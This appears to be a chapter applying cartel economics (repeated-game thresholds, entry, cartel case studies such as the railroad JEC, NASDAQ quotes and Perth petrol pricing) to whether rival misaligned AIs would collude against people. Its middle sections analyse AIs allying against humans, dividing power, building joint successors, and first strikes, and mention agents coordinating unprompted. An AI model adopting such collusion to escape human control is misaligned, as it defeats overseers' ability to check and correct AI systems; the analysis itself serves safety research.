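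Suppose that fifty customers come to A and B in a quiet week and 150 in a busy one, and that each kind of week is equally likely. For the case in which demand swings by a fraction ε either side of its average, Ivaldi and colleagues give the threshold for two sellers as

δ ≥ (1 + ε) / (2 + ε).

Here ε is 0.5, so the sellers need a δ of at least 0.60 to charge $10 every week. If δ is only 0.55, they can still charge $10 in quiet weeks, but in busy weeks they can sustain at most $6.19. At that price each seller earns $314 in a busy week. Undercutting would earn it another $314, but the price war that followed would cost it the same amount.

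So the price falls when business is good, although nobody has cheated and no punishment is under way. Rotemberg and Saloner knew that this contradicted the common view that price wars come with recessions. They presented evidence for their view in an earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984). When American national output grew one percentage point faster, the real price of cement grew about half a point to one point more slowly. In the car industry, a study by Timothy Bresnahan found that competitive pricing best explained the boom year of 1955, while collusion fitted the weaker years on either side. The cement result is suggestive at best because, as Rotemberg and Saloner concede, their estimates leave out other influences on the price, such as the industry's capacity.

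Predictable cycles in demand disrupt collusion more than random swings do. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that collusion is hardest to sustain when demand is still high but about to fall, because a cheater then gains a lot immediately and gives up only the small profits of the lean periods ahead. But swings in demand have a limited effect when there are very few sellers. Two sellers whose δ is above 0.67 can keep the price at $10 through random swings of any size that this formula covers, even if no customers come in the quiet weeks.

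### New sellers, new inventions and unequal rivals

Ivaldi and colleagues list conditions that help or hinder collusion. For many of these, they work out how each one changes the threshold of 0.50 for two equal sellers. Two of the most important conditions concern whether the colluding sellers will keep the market to themselves.

A new seller can undo collusion by taking customers as soon as the price rises. The chance that one will enter also makes collusion harder to sustain. Suppose that each week, with probability μ, a newcomer enters for that week and charges $2. In those weeks A and B earn nothing whether or not they have kept to their understanding, so they have less to lose from a price war. The threshold becomes 1 / (2 − μ). With an even chance of entry it is 0.67, the same as with a permanent third seller, and it approaches 1 as entry becomes certain. For this reason, Ivaldi and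 colleagues say that sellers cannot sustain collusion without barriers to entry.

Innovation has a similar effect. If in each period there is a chance ρ that an invention drives a seller out of the market, the threshold is 1 / (2(1 − ρ)), whether the inventor is one of the two sellers or an outsider. At ρ = 0.25 the threshold is 0.67. At ρ = 0.5 collusion is impossible, because no seller is patient enough to protect a business that has an even chance of being gone by the next period.

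The length of a period matters a great deal. If sellers need a year to respond to a price cut, a 50% chance of an upheaval each year rules out collusion. If they need only a week, the chance of an upheaval in that time is about 1.3%, and the threshold for two sellers is barely above 0.50. The table combines innovation with the formula for delay to give the longest time cheating can go unseen without destroying the $10 price.

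| Equal sellers | With 5% yearly interest alone | With an even chance of an upheaval each year as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 years | 11 months |
| 4 | 6 years | Under 5 months |
| 10 | 2 years | 7 weeks |

Cheating is therefore most likely to break up collusion in a fast-moving industry with several rivals who can't easily observe one another. Two rivals in the same industry who could see each other's prices every day would still have no reason to undercut each other.

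Collusion also requires rivals to be reasonably similar. Suppose B's unit cost is $4 and A's is still $2. B can't sell below $4 without making a loss, so in a price war A charges just under $4, takes all hundred customers and earns about $200 a week. A therefore has less to fear from a war, and its threshold rises to 0.67. If B's cost were $6, A would earn about $400 a week during the war, as much as it makes from half the market at $10, and would have no reason to collude. An unequal split can lower the threshold. With B's cost at $4, it falls to 0.57 if A serves 57 of the hundred customers, but the two firms would find it hard to settle on that split without talking.

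Differences in capacity also encourage cheating, because a large seller can take many customers by undercutting and a small rival can do little to punish it. Differences in quality do the same, because a seller with a better product earns more from each customer it takes and has less to fear from a rival's low prices.

Some sellers care less about the future than others. Economists and regulators call a seller that refuses to go along with the others a *maverick*, and impatience is one possible cause. Suppose A and B have a δ of 0.7 and a third seller, C, has a δ of 0.5. A and B will each stay at $10 only if they have at least 30 customers, which leaves at most 40 for C. But C will undercut them unless it has at least 50, so the high price can't last. If A and B were more patient, with a δ of 0.9, each would need only 10 customers. That would leave up to 80 for C, so it could have the 50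 it needs. Ivaldi and colleagues advise finding out why a seller is a maverick, because the cause may be temporary.

### Buyers who set the sellers against each other

Bulk orders, such as the US government's orders for vaccines, can undo collusion even between patient sellers. Suppose δ is 0.9, and a buyer offers A and B a contract as large as ten ordinary weeks of trade. If they share it at $10, each earns $4,000. A seller who undercuts slightly earns nearly $8,000, a gain of nearly $4,000. The price war that follows will cost it only $3,600 in today's money, so it undercuts, and the buyer benefits from competition that ordinary customers don't get. Powerful buyers can also design their tenders to make collusion harder, for example by hiding the losing bids. Opening sealed bids in public makes collusion easier, as Stigler noted, because each seller learns what its rivals are offering.

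The hundred customers of A and B could do the same only if they could combine their orders and commit to buying from whoever wins. Each buys a single unit, so no seller has much reason to give up $10 for any one of them.

In some markets a seller can gain so much by cheating once that no later punishment can deter it. Ivaldi and colleagues mention products that become more useful as more people use them, such as software people need to work together. A seller who undercuts may attract a rush of customers and become the lasting leader, and the others can't easily win those customers back. Large, irreversible investments can have the same effect. If A has secretly built a factory that will last for decades, B can do little except adjust to it. The economist Kai-Uwe Kühn showed that rivals cannot collude over capacity when demand is constant and factories never wear out. When demand grows, it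 is less clear whether they can collude, because A also has to worry that B will build the next factory first.

### Holding back on some things and not others

Rivals may compete on price but collude over something else, or the reverse. Stigler thought this depends on whether the sellers can recognize the policy that would suit them all and whether they can see when someone departs from it. A seller soon learns when a rival spends more on advertising or product quality, because the results are visible, but secret deals over patents are much harder to spot.

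Nobody can say which line of research would be best for all the rivals, and a company can work on a new product for years before the others hear about it. For these reasons, Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion over research very unlikely. They add that innovation makes collusion over prices harder, and they rank it with entry barriers and the frequency of interaction among the conditions that matter most. In innovation-driven markets, they say, collusion is unlikely to be a serious concern.

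Rivals can also make collusion easier by tying their businesses together. A company that owns part of its rival loses some of its own money when it undercuts that rival, and partners in a joint venture can punish a cheater by investing less in the venture. Telephone companies must make agreements to connect each other's calls, and these agreements give them another way to retaliate and can directly encourage high prices. So rivals who need to cooperate on one part of their business may find it easier to stop competing on the rest.

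Stigler's example of a policy that rivals can easily agree on was favorable legislation, which gives them a clear common aim, unlike research. Two companies could therefore compete to develop better products while jointly supporting laws that keep newcomers out. Those laws would remove one of the main obstacles to colluding on prices.

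## What each side expects of a few AI powers

Some writers on advanced AI have asked whether people could protect themselves by playing AIs off against one another. They call an AI *misaligned* if its goals conflict with what people want. Several misaligned AIs would probably also have goals that conflict with one another's. If the AIs were about equally strong, people could reward whichever one helped them against the others, much as the hundred customers reward the seller with the lower price.

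Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think competition among AIs would fail to protect people. On their book's website, in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they compare the plan to a few children nominally governing a city of sociopaths. At first the children benefit because the sociopaths belong to warring factions. The children also use a chest of treasure to pay anyone who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares think the children will lose power once the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

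The chest stands for the customers' money. A cuts its price because that is the only way to get money from B's customers. If A and B could take the money by force, they would not bother with prices, but they would have to agree on how to divide it and trust each other long enough to carry out the robbery. The sociopaths start out as enemies, and any of them could earn a reward by betraying the plot, so it isn't obvious that they could make a deal and keep it.

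Yudkowsky and Soares add that misaligned AIs would try hardest to collude when people are using them to help build a superintelligence that reliably serves people. Once that work succeeds, the misaligned AIs will never have another chance to get what they want. A and B each had a reason to cheat the other when they knew that their market would close after week 52. Here the known ending is bad for all the AIs, so they have a reason to put off their quarrels until they have dealt with the people.

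### How rivals might come to trust one another

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Ruthenis, 2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes some ways rival AIs might reach a deal. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) One way relies on the AIs reasoning alike. In any situation, an AI has a best way to pursue its goals, and better reasoners come closer to finding it. Two superintelligent AIs might therefore reason so similarly that each could predict the other's decision by working out its own.

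Ruthenis compares the AI powers to two criminals whom the police question separately. The two have agreed to say they were at a café, and they know each other so well that they will give the same answer when the police ask what they ate. People would be like a third suspect, whom the two hardly know. He can't guess their answers, so his story is the one that looks like a lie.

By this argument, if A is sure that B will choose the same price, it only has to compare the rows of the table where the two prices are equal, so it would pick $10 even if they play only once. Chamberlin's sellers reasoned similarly, but they relied on a rival seeing a price cut and then matching it, whereas here neither seller has to see the other's price.

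This requires much more than good prediction. If A predicts that B will charge $10 whatever A does, A's best price is still $9.99. A has a reason to stay at $10 only if its decision to undercut would mean that B had decided to undercut too. Ruthenis argues that any scheme for betraying the others would occur to all the AIs at once, so none would gain from it. That is plausible for exact copies but much less clear for systems that different developers trained differently, even if they all reason very well.

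Rivals might also inspect one another's minds. Stigler's sellers had to infer secret discounts from where customers went. If A could read B's plans, A would know about a discount before B gave it. The delay k in the formula for delayed detection, δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n, would then fall to zero, so any number of sellers could hold the price at $10, however impatient they were.

The AIs could go further and build a joint successor. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligent AIs would learn to write down their own goals exactly. They could then create a new system whose goals are a weighted sum of theirs, and hand it all their resources. If A had 60% of the power and B 40%, the new system might give A's goals a weight of 0.6 and B's 0.4. This would be like a merger between firms, which leaves no rival to undercut, so the arrangement would not need threats to hold it together.

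Until the successor is running, though, each AI can try to rig it in its own favor. Ruthenis accepts that this may be hard to prevent, but notes that people sometimes build international institutions despite similar suspicions. Cryptographic methods might also let each AI withhold approval unless the successor has the agreed goals. The plan could still fail if an AI's goals are too messy to write down, or if an AI can show its rivals one program while running another.

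People could not join such a deal on the same terms. In Ruthenis's scenario they rely on rivalry because they haven't learned to build AIs that share their goals, so they also could not check whether the successor shared them. An AI that had solved this problem could explain the solution to them, but it would then have to share with another party and get nothing in return.

### Who talks to whom, and how often

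Ruthenis thinks both of these arguments are plausible but unnecessary, because human rivals already combine against weaker groups. His examples include oligarchs who hate one another and still exploit the same population. He says this happens because the powerful negotiate with one another faster and more often than with the weak, so they have more chances to adjust each bargain in their own favor.

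He illustrates this with a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations that are old enemies. A member of the tribe offers to guide one nation to the resources it wants, and to help it trap the other, in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation considers it seriously. But before the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations meet many times, and their diplomats hint at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage over each other. Soon both sides know about the scheme, so a trap is harder to carry out, and the rival nation can make a better offer of its own. The nations then strike a deal at the tribe's expense.

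The tribe's offer, like the secret discounts Stigler described, loses most of its value once the rival knows about it. If AI powers learned of every offer people made to any of them, people would struggle to win even small concessions by bargaining separately.

But frequent conversation is not enough to keep a deal in place, because a party that doesn't fear the consequences can still gain by breaking it. Ruthenis's story explains how rivals might reach an understanding against outsiders, but not what would stop either nation from breaking it later. The nations also talk openly to each other, so their deal is closer to an explicit cartel than to tacit collusion, which rivals have less need for when they can talk freely.

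A commenter on the essay disputes its account of history, saying that European colonizers fought one another constantly and cooperated very little, and that native peoples took different sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonized peoples ended up better off. The commenter didn't claim that they generally did, but said that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and that the choice of allies probably mattered. If so, rivalry among the colonizers reduced some native peoples' losses but didn't prevent them.

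### Few and alike, or many and varied

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent AIs from colluding. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he objects to imagining all capable AIs as a single group that confronts humanity. He lists conditions that make collusion robust or fragile, and they closely resemble those economists have found for cartels.

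| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Counterpart among sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Few AIs are involved | Many are involved | Two sellers need a δ of 0.50, and ten need 0.90 |
| It can succeed without some of them | One defector ruins it | A seller able to supply all hundred customers can end the $10 price alone |
| The AIs have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ or their aims conflict | Sellers with equal costs settle on a price more easily |
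| Any two can communicate | Information passes through a few narrow channels | Sellers who can talk can form an explicit cartel |
| They decide repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decides once and sees little | Public weekly prices make cheating easy to catch |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack this knowledge | A threat works only on a seller who expects it |

Drexler says people can choose the conditions in the middle column when they build AI systems, and often have practical reasons to do so anyway. For example, a developer who wants reliable answers may use several different systems to propose answers and others to check them for mistakes. He concludes that even systems nobody trusts individually could be safe to use together.

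Drexler's argument concerns systems whose makers decide how many there are, what they know and whom they can talk to. Lasting AI powers, by contrast, would be few, would deal with one another repeatedly, and could probably talk whenever they liked. Most of the conditions he lists would therefore favor collusion, although the powers might still have very different aims.

The standard objection is that the conditions probably wouldn't hold even in a system that people designed. If twenty AIs much cleverer than their designers would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, they have a strong reason to look for a way to cooperate, and they may find one that the designers never considered. Their goals need not be similar, as long as there is some outcome that they all prefer to being under people's control.

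Two AIs with different plans for the world can have a common interest in stopping people from switching them off, although defenders of rivalry sometimes reply that such AIs are playing a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Suppose each AI scores 1 if it ends up controlling everything and 0 if it doesn't. If the two defeat humanity and then toss a coin for control, each scores 0.5 on average. If people switch both of them off, each scores 0, so the game is not zero-sum.

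The two AIs share that interest only if people threaten both of them. If people threaten only one, the other may do better by siding with people. If people threaten neither, an AI has no special reason to ally with its rival against them, but people may also have little to offer as allies.

An intermediate view accepts Drexler's case for large groups but not for pairs. It holds that two AIs with no other constraints would almost certainly collude once they were capable enough, but that a large and varied group could avoid it if its designers took enough care. The repeated game only partly supports this distinction, because even a thousand sellers can be patient enough to collude if they reprice every week. More AIs would help people mainly by making it harder for the AIs to agree on terms and notice who has cheated, and very capable AIs might easily overcome those difficulties.

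A million agents that run on three models may behave more like three players than a million, because copies of one model have much the same goals and can predict one another well. In July 2026, many agents from a single developer coordinated without being asked, which is evidence about how copies behave, not rivals.

### Alliances, with and without people

The question of a deal arises only if several AI powers stay roughly equal. Whether they do depends largely on how far ahead the leader is and how quickly its AI can improve itself. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's AI is about 1.7 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every week, the leader's AI is about 8,000 times as capable and may be able to ignore its rivals. Developers have usually needed months to train a new model, so the slower pace seems more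 likely. An AI that learned to improve itself without retraining could shorten that time a great deal.

Weaker powers can also combine against a leader. If the leader has a strength of 3 and its three rivals have a strength of 2 each, the leader can beat any one of them but not two together. In multiplayer strategy games, the other players often gang up on one who gets too far ahead, and the game may settle into two alliances of about equal strength.

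An alliance of this kind protects the weaker AIs from the stronger one, but it protects people only if they are members. The allies and the leader may prefer a settlement to a permanent stalemate, and could, for example, divide everything in proportion to their strength. So a balance of power can let several AIs survive for a long time without making any of them compete for people's favor.

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay expects a more hopeful alliance, because some of the AIs will probably be partly aligned, meaning that they care to some extent about what people want. These AIs could form a natural coalition around that shared concern. The remaining AIs might ally in response, but only out of necessity. The commenter compares this with the Second World War, when the Allies had democracy in common, while the Axis powers would probably have turned on one another if they had won. The Soviet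 Union fits this comparison poorly because, as the commenter acknowledges, it sided with the Axis before joining the Allies and was in conflict with the West as soon as the war ended.

Partly aligned AIs may also misunderstand what people want in different ways, so that a compromise among them comes closer to it than any one of them would. That works only if their mistakes are largely independent. Developers train their systems on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the systems probably share many mistakes.

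Whether an AI would undercut its rival may depend on how much it cares about people. Suppose A values each dollar customers gain at w dollars of its own profit, while B cares only about profit. If A cuts its price and B responds by charging $2 from then on, A earns nothing instead of $400 a week, but customers gain $800 a week, which A values at 800w dollars.

- If w is above 0.5, A prefers the price war to the understanding. B's threat no longer deters it, and the customers get the low price.
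- If w is 0.1, the price war is worth only $80 a week to A. A will stay at $10 as long as its δ is at least 0.56, which is barely higher than the 0.50 needed by a seller who cares nothing for the customers.

So A would act like a maverick only if it cared a good deal about the customers. With a slight concern for them, it would go along with the high price like any other seller. (The numbers come from this particular market, but a patient seller with a weak preference would face the same choice elsewhere.)

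### What it would mean for an AI power to cut its price

Suppose two AI powers run most of a country's farms, hospitals and factories, and each serves half the population. In return, each power takes a share of what people produce or some control over how they live. People might give up money, work, information, freedom or a say in decisions.

The competitive price corresponds to the terms at which neither power would gain by offering people something better, and the monopoly price to the terms a single power would choose if it had no rivals. A and B are limited by people's freedom to keep their money, but an AI power that could take what it wanted would not be, so people could end up worse off than if the powers had never existed.

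A deviation that helps people would be one power offering them better terms. For example, it might take a smaller share of what people produce, to draw some of the other power's population. The other power could punish it by matching the offer. People would gain from this contest, as customers gain from a price war, and the powers would want to avoid it for the same reason that A and B do.

Two things could make it rare for one power to break a tacit agreement by offering people better terms. Its rival would easily notice an offer to millions of people, just as a seller would notice a competitor's discounts to many small customers. The offer would also work only if people were free to leave one power for the other. The powers could prevent people from leaving by dividing the population between them and turning away anyone who tried to switch. Each would then have a monopoly over its share.

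Rivals can't easily observe each other's research, which is one reason Ivaldi and his co-authors doubted that companies could collude over it. AI powers might therefore all offer people the same poor terms while still racing to improve their abilities. People would benefit from that race only if the powers had a reason to share the results with them. One power could also pull far enough ahead to eliminate its rivals.

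### When one move can end the game

The threat of a price war deters sellers from undercutting each other because a seller that is undercut can still respond. An AI power may be able to stop its rival from responding, for example by disabling its computers. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on the dangers of many people controlling AGIs, compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.) The power that strikes first probably wins, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter an attack.

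None of these writers puts numbers on the choice. The following calculation is a simple illustration and comes from none of their works. Two equal powers share something worth V, so each has V/2. V includes everything they expect to get in the future. Either can launch a first strike at a cost of c. With probability p the striker wins and takes everything, and otherwise it loses everything. Keeping to the deal pays when

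V/2 ≥ pV − c, which means p ≤ 1/2 + c/V.

If an attacker would lose nothing by striking, the two powers can share peacefully only while an attacker has no better than an even chance of winning. If a strike would lose the attacker a tenth of the value at stake, the deal holds as long as the chance of winning is at most 60%. If it would lose the attacker half or more, neither power has a reason to attack, even if it is certain to win.

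Patience helped the deal last in the repeated pricing game, but it no longer does, because the winner of a strike gets all the income from then on. Suppose the two powers share $800 a week and a strike costs the striker $2,000 once.

| δ | What the whole future is worth (V) | Highest p at which the deal holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $4,000 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | $8,000 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | $80,000 | 0.53 |

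For very patient powers, a cost of $2,000 is trivial compared with the prize, so even a small advantage from striking first is enough to end the deal. If the war instead permanently destroys a quarter of what they are fighting over, and the striker loses nothing else, the deal holds while p is at most 0.67, however patient they are.

Fear of attack can also end a deal that both powers would like to keep. Suppose p is 0.60 and striking reduces the attacker's payoff by 15% of V. The deal can hold, because p is below the limit of 0.65. But a power that waits and suffers a first strike has only a 40% chance of surviving to take everything. Striking first is worth 0.45V, sharing in peace is worth 0.5V and waiting for an attack is worth 0.4V. If A thinks B is more likely than not to strike first, A does better to attack. B can reason the same way about A. The powers might avoid this if they could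 inspect each other's plans, which is why the dispute over whether AIs could do so matters.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* compares the situation with nuclear deterrence, which has avoided a nuclear war so far with only nine participants. A first strike is far more dangerous for the attacker if the target can still fire back. AI powers could try to preserve their ability to retaliate by keeping copies of themselves in many places. The essay also raises the concern that the number of AGIs will keep growing, since each new one could strike.

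Adding powers can also make an attack less tempting. With n equal powers, each has V/n, and the deal holds while p is at most 1/n + c/V. Suppose c is a tenth of V and a striker has a 70% chance of beating any one rival. With two powers, p is 0.70 and the limit is 0.60, so the deal fails. With five, the striker must beat four rivals. If its chances against each are independent, p falls to 0.24, which is below the limit of 0.30, so the deal holds. But if one new weapon would work equally well against every rival, p stays at 0.70 and the deal fails by a wider margin than it did with two.

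Powers that feared attack from newcomers might cooperate to keep them out. The same essay suggests that a coalition of AGIs and the people directing them could monitor the whole world to stop others from building more AGIs. That might make a first strike less likely, but it would also create a barrier to entry, which helps sellers collude.

People do not gain from a first strike the way customers gain from a price cut. If A destroys B, customers are left with one seller, who can charge $10 without worrying about competitors.

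## How long human cartels and silent understandings last

In theory, a few rivals can hold a high price for years or fall out within weeks, and human sellers have done both. One of the cases economists have studied most closely is the Joint Executive Committee, a group of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. American law did not yet forbid cartels, so the railroads worked in the open. They set an official rate and gave each member a share of the traffic, and the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* published weekly reports on them.

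### Price wars on the railroads

Robert Porter, co-author of a theory of how price wars can break out even when nobody has cheated, used these reports in *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983). His data cover the 328 weeks from January 1880 to April 1886. They include the weekly rate for grain, the tons shipped, and whether the Great Lakes were open to ships (Mariuzzo and Walsh, *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, 2013). The rate averaged about 25 cents per hundred pounds but ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents. The cartel had three to five members at any one time.

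A low rate does not prove that there was a price war. When the ice melted, shippers could send grain by lake and canal, which took three weeks instead of three days but cost much less, and the railroads had to respond. Porter therefore estimated two equations together. One gave the amount of grain shippers would send at each rate, with the lakes open or closed. The other gave the rate the railroads would charge given their costs, and it included a hidden switch between cooperation and price war. He then worked out which position of the switch best explained each week's rate. If costs and demand had accounted for all the changes in rates, the switch would not have improved the fit, but it clearly did.

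This method classifies 246 weeks as cooperative and 82 as price wars. Porter estimated that the rate was about 66% higher with cooperation than in a price war under the same conditions, and that the railroads carried about a third less grain. Their revenue was only about 11% higher, but they also spent less because they carried less grain.

The trade press kept its own count of the weeks in which the cartel held together.

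| Year | Weeks in the data | Stable weeks, trade press | Stable weeks, Porter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |

The two counts show the same good and bad years until 1886 but differ widely on how bad 1885 was. Porter's method allows only two states, cooperation and price war, so it may count a half-kept agreement as cooperation, or a rate that was low for some unrecorded reason as a war.

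If cheating set off the price wars, one railroad's share of the traffic should have looked unusual just beforehand. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tried four measures of unusual shares and found little sign that any of them mattered, but he found that unexpected changes in demand did. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached the same conclusion from grain prices, finding that the cartel tended to break down after traders in New York had misjudged where the price was going. This is roughly what Green and Porter's theory predicts. The cartel was also much less stable in the two years after a new competitor, the Chicago and Atlantic, entered in mid-1883, though the timing alone doesn't show that its entry was the cause.

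Another cartel from the same years, among the companies that carried parcels by rail, never broke down. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) suggests that debt explains the difference. The railroads had borrowed heavily, while the express companies were creditors, and the risk of bankruptcy lowers a company's δ, the weight it gives to future profits.

### What brings cartels to an end

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed the many studies of how long cartels last and found an average of about five years, but few cartels are close to that average. Many collapse in less than a year, many others last between five and ten, and some go on for decades, so there are plenty of examples to support either the view that rivals will cheat or the view that they will keep cooperating.

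The causes of collapse fit Stigler's account less well. Cheating and poor monitoring ended some cartels, but the most frequent causes were new sellers and quarrels over how to adjust the terms when conditions changed. Price wars often grew out of those quarrels. Successful cartels made cheating difficult by setting up joint sales agencies or reporting their sales to one another, rather than relying only on punishment. In one sample of international cartels from the 1990s, four in five exchanged sales figures.

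As a cartel ages, the two main dangers to it change: the danger from its own members falls, and the danger from outsiders grows. Members get better at bargaining, and in some industries sellers formed one cartel after another, each lasting longer than the one before. But the longer a price stays high, the more time outsiders have to build a business that can undercut it. If AI powers resembled these cartels, people would have more to hope for from a newcomer than from a member that broke the agreement, so an agreement among the powers to keep newcomers out would be especially dangerous.

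*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study of international cartels, found that a cartel was much less likely to break up if it had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fall apart. This is consistent with the theory, in which the best threat is one that nobody ever has to carry out. It doesn't show that punishment destroys cartels, since a cartel with serious disagreements may be prone both to punish and to collapse. The study also found that changes in a company's own discount rate affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not, which fits the contrast between the indebted railroads and the express companies.

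All these figures come from cartels that somebody found or that left records. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) draws on more than 500 American cases from 1961 to 2013, all chosen by prosecutors. This selection can make cartels seem to last longer or shorter than they do. Suppose half of all cartels would last one year if left alone and half would last ten, and the authorities catch a tenth of the active ones each year. They would catch 10% of the short cartels and 65% of the long ones, so short cartels would make up only 13% of the record. But the long cartels they caught would have lasted only 4.6 years on average. The average cartel in the record would therefore have lasted 4.2 years, compared with 5.5 years without any arrests. Stigler also warned that the most successful cartels may not be in the record at all.

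Surveys of this kind also provide little information about sellers who collude without an agreement, because tacit collusion has no founding date or minutes, and the evidence for it comes from prices.

### Stock dealers who skipped the odd eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers on NASDAQ, an American stock market, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer posted a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and earned the difference, called the spread. Dozens of dealers might quote the same popular stock, so competition should often have narrowed the spread to one eighth, or 12.5 cents.

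Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded NASDAQ stocks, including Apple, dealers hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Using only even eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them therefore lost at least $250, where a spread of one eighth would have cost $125. Neither trading volume nor the other usual influences on spreads could explain the missing prices. Christie and Schultz said they had no conclusive proof of collusion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), and a senior official of the association that ran NASDAQ called their study irresponsible.

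Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use odd eighths on May 27, and that the average spread fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. The cost of dealing in Microsoft shares can't have halved overnight, so the dealers evidently had been able to charge less all along.

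For this to be collusion, a dealer who narrowed the spread must have risked retaliation. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argue that because quotes carried the dealer's name, others could harass that dealer or refuse to trade with it. They predicted and found that dealers used the forbidden prices more often when they could post quotes anonymously.

*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* offers an innocent explanation based on preference trading, in which a broker sends its orders to a chosen dealer who promises to match the best price anyone is quoting. A dealer who narrows the spread then wins few orders, while everyone has to trade at the better price. Cornerstone Research's *NASDAQ Market Makers Antitrust Litigation*, written by consultants the dealers' lawyers had hired, calls collusion "extraordinarily unlikely". Preference trading explains why no single dealer would bother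 to narrow its spread, but not why so many narrowed theirs on the same day.

### How Perth's petrol stations learned to move together

The NASDAQ dealers' habit was already established when Christie and Schultz found it, but in Perth, Australia, researchers could watch such a habit develop. A state scheme called Fuelwatch requires petrol stations to submit the next day's prices by 2 pm. The government publishes them that afternoon, and each station must charge its submitted price for 24 hours. Retailers therefore choose simultaneously, like A and B, and then see exactly what everyone else chose. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) uses 1.6 million of these prices, covering 15 years.

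BP ran 22% of the stations. Caltex and the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths ran about 15% each, and independents ran most of the rest. Prices moved in a cycle: a jump of about 11 cents a litre, followed by small cuts every day until the next jump. Before 2009 the jumps could come on any day of the week. Then the retailers' habits changed:

- In April 2009, after an oil-price shock had interrupted the cycle, BP began raising its prices every Wednesday. The others followed on Thursdays.
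- In August, Caltex moved its increases to Fridays and the others went with it. BP stuck to Wednesdays for four months, which left its prices 10–15% above its rivals' for two days every week. When it gave up and moved to Fridays too, the cycle fell apart.
- In March 2010, BP skipped a Wednesday and raised prices at 38 stations on the Thursday. A week later Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all chose Thursday, and BP went back to leading on Wednesdays with some of its stations.
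- About ten weeks later, BP skipped another Wednesday. Caltex raised its prices on Thursday anyway, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. BP resumed its lead the next week.
- When BP repeated the test in 2011 and 2012, Coles and Woolworths moved on Thursday without a lead. In August 2012 BP stopped leading for good.

It cost BP less to raise prices first as its rivals learned to follow. By January 2011 it was raising prices first at only 12 to 16 stations each Wednesday, and it later changed which stations led every few weeks so that none got a reputation for being expensive.

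The retailers also began cutting prices by exactly two cents a day between jumps. A station could gain a great deal by cutting more, since earlier research suggested that a 1% cut raises a station's sales by about 20%. Yet by January 2012 about nine in ten stations at BP, Coles and Woolworths kept to two cents, as did two-thirds of Caltex's. Six such cuts take 12 cents off the price by the next Wednesday, so the price after the jump determined prices for the whole week. BP gradually raised its Wednesday margin from 14.2 to 17 cents, and the other retailers' margins rose too. When BP no longer led, a station priced two cents above the others on Thursday usually cut four cents on Friday to match them again.

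The average margin in Perth rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 afterwards. Margins were rising in other Australian cities too, but Perth's rose by 1.0 to 3.5 cents more, depending on the years and weighting used. Byrne and de Roos can't rule out that the retailers also spoke to one another, but companies that had reached an agreement by talking would probably not have needed three years of trial and error.

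Silent coordination went less smoothly in Melbourne, where retailers could change their prices at any hour and see one another's through a private data service. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes three turbulent years of price wars and experiments before the leaders found a structure that the others accepted. The whole change took five years. The main dispute was over timing. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* explains that Woolworths agreed to follow price increases if it could wait a few hours and pick up customers meanwhile. When Woolworths waited too long, the dominant retailer let the price collapse, once to below the wholesale cost for four weeks. Drivers benefited from the 18 most chaotic months, but margins ended up about 30% higher. The Melbourne retailers coordinated without phone calls, whereas an explicit petrol cartel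 in Quebec had used as many as 65 in a day to arrange a single increase.

### Two, three, four or five sellers in a laboratory

In a laboratory, economists can be sure that sellers don't communicate secretly, which is rarely possible in real markets. They can also choose the number of sellers. Many of these experiments use a Cournot market, in which each seller decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Sellers in such a market make some profit even when they compete. Suppose the price is $100 minus the number of units on sale, and each unit costs $1 to produce. Two competing sellers who play once would produce 66 units between them and sell them at $34 each. A monopolist would produce about 50 units and charge about $50 each.

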